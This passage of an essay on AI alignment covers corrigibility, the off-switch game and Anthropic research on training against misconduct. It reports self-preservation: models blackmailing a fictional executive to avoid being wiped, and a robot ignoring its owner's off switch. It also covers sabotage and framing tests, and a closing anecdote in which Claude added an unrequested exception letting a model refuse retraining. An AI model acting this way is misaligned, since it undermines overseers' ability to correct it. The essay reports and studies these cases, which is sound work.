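Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a way round this in 2016. Suppose a robot doesn't know exactly what its owner wants, and thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets her decide, and she always stops bad plans and allows good ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

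This depends on how much the robot trusts her judgement. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *r*, whether the plan is good or bad, the value of letting her decide is

0.6 × (1 − *r*) × 10 − 0.4 × *r* × 10 = 6 − 10*r*,

which is less than 2 if she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Once the robot has learned enough to be 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, it will ignore her if she is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Its certainty could be mistaken, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed how easily a machine can misread what a person wants.

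A different approach is to train the AI to accept instructions, whatever it thinks of them. Carlsmith's (2025) plan in *Giving AIs safe motivations* starts by making sure that an AI follows instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully rebel, and then needs that obedience to carry over to situations where it could. Nobody can safely test those situations by trial and error, which is also a difficulty for the plan to write a perfect goal. But "stop when told to" is much simpler to specify than "do what humanity would want on reflection".

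Designing a corrigible AI still raises some philosophical questions. An AI that talks its owner out of ever using the off switch hasn't disabled the switch, but few people would call that AI corrigible. Its designers would need to say how manipulation differs from good advice, which is much like asking which arguments should be allowed to change a person's values. They would also have to decide who may give the orders, because a corrigible AI controlled by slave owners would accept correction from them.

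### What current models learn

Developers train today's leading AI models without a formal definition of their goal. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good conduct, on feedback, and in some cases on written principles. Anthropic calls the principles for its Claude models a constitution. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied which kinds of further training change how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover.

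The researchers started from a known failure, in which some models blackmailed a fictional executive called Kyle. In that test, a model that handles a company's email learns that Kyle is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Two other tests checked whether the model would sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and averaged the rate of misconduct over the three tests. They measured the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

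| Further training | Tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Almost identical examples of good behaviour made surprisingly little difference. To get better reasoning, the researchers added an instruction while the model wrote its answers, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and to work within society's rules. They deleted the instruction before using the answers for training.

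The advice conversations were even more effective for their size, although in each one a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Claude wrote these conversations too, and as a last step it compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit, where practice on situations like the tests did not reduce misconduct. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail.

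Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an act is right can work better than only showing it the act. But they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. No set of tests could rule out rare failures. If a model passed 1,000 varied tests without a mistake, one could be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of *similar* situations.

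### Knowing values and acting on them

One model that chose blackmail had written beforehand that its plan might count as blackmail. It went ahead because being wiped would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal. It could apply the relevant moral concept to its own plan, but this didn't stop it. Yudkowsky had already distinguished between what a machine understands and what it aims at in his reply to Hibbard. Early writers on Friendly AI expected that explaining human values to a machine would be a large part of the work. Language models have learned much about these values from human writing, so the remaining difficulty is making that knowledge govern what they do.

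Two other findings suggest that a model can associate good values with a character without those values governing everything the model does. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and some difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

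Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues, who were looking for methods that generalise, also report some that don't. After training on situations like the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the reasons a model gives may reveal less about what drives it.

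A finished theory of ethics would not remove this problem. Nobody knows how to insert a utility function into a large neural network, so even with the correct theory, engineers would probably have to teach it much as they now teach the constitution, with documents, examples and rewards, and then test whether the model acted on it in strange situations. The theory could still help them choose better training examples. When the researchers used a model of human preferences to choose theirs, the results were even worse than 15 per cent, apparently because that model was a poor guide to what an AI should do in such cases.

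Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned", though he is still very worried about future systems. He would probably choose the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of a median human. Nobody can compute either one, so nobody can check whether he is right.

### Asking AI to finish the theory

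As Porter had expected, non-human AI arrived before simulated researchers, and in 2025 he suggested using it to help complete the theory. He wrote that if he worked at a leading AI company, he might give draft theories to a large group of AI researchers as a starting point. He mentioned PRISM, which he described as a decision theory derived from the brain, and a formal theory of alignment based on an account of cognition called FMI. His model for the group was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes many versions of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best.

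AI agents can already do impressive research when their results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting from the humans' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. But standard tests measured each kind of behaviour, and Chen and colleagues distinguish such work from tasks that only human judgement can assess, where errors may go unnoticed.

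In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Those agents were not working on ethics, and later ones may do better. The result is reassuring in one respect, since the reviewers could tell that the papers were bad.

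Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has long worried about what happens when people can't tell whether a philosophical argument is good. Nobody knows exactly what makes one good, so nobody knows how to train a machine to produce good arguments instead of merely convincing ones. AI might then speed up technology far more than philosophy, and people would gain enormous power before they knew how to use it. He also fears that persuasive machines could change people's values for the worse.

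Suppose one draft theory of ethics in 20 is right, and human reviewers accept 90 per cent of right drafts and 10 per cent of wrong ones. An accepted draft then has about a 32 per cent chance of being right. If the AI becomes so persuasive that reviewers accept 40 per cent of wrong drafts, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. Producing thousands of drafts and keeping the one that reviewers like best could lower the chance further, because this is a search for the highest score on an imperfect test, like the machine's search through 10 million plans.

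AI could still do much of the work safely. If an AI finds a contradiction in a theory, or a case where the theory's definition gives the wrong answer, people can check the result. Corrigible machines would also remove the deadline, since people could spend decades on a draft before giving any system a permanent goal. Carlsmith hopes for AIs that do what he calls "human-like philosophy", though two of them could still disagree as much as the two Nadias.

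A small incident shows how an AI might influence a theory it was only supposed to help write. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026), a LessWrong user describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would train a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception Lundqvist hadn't requested, which allowed a model to decline to make changes it found abhorrent. When Lundqvist later asked about the exception, Claude found no recorded reason for it. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, and because the exception spoiled the experiment, the results aren't evidence about whether such training works. Lundqvist had a clue that something was wrong because the model's rate of consent to retraining stayed at zero however much of the training it received, but no such test would reveal a similar exception in a draft theory of ethics.
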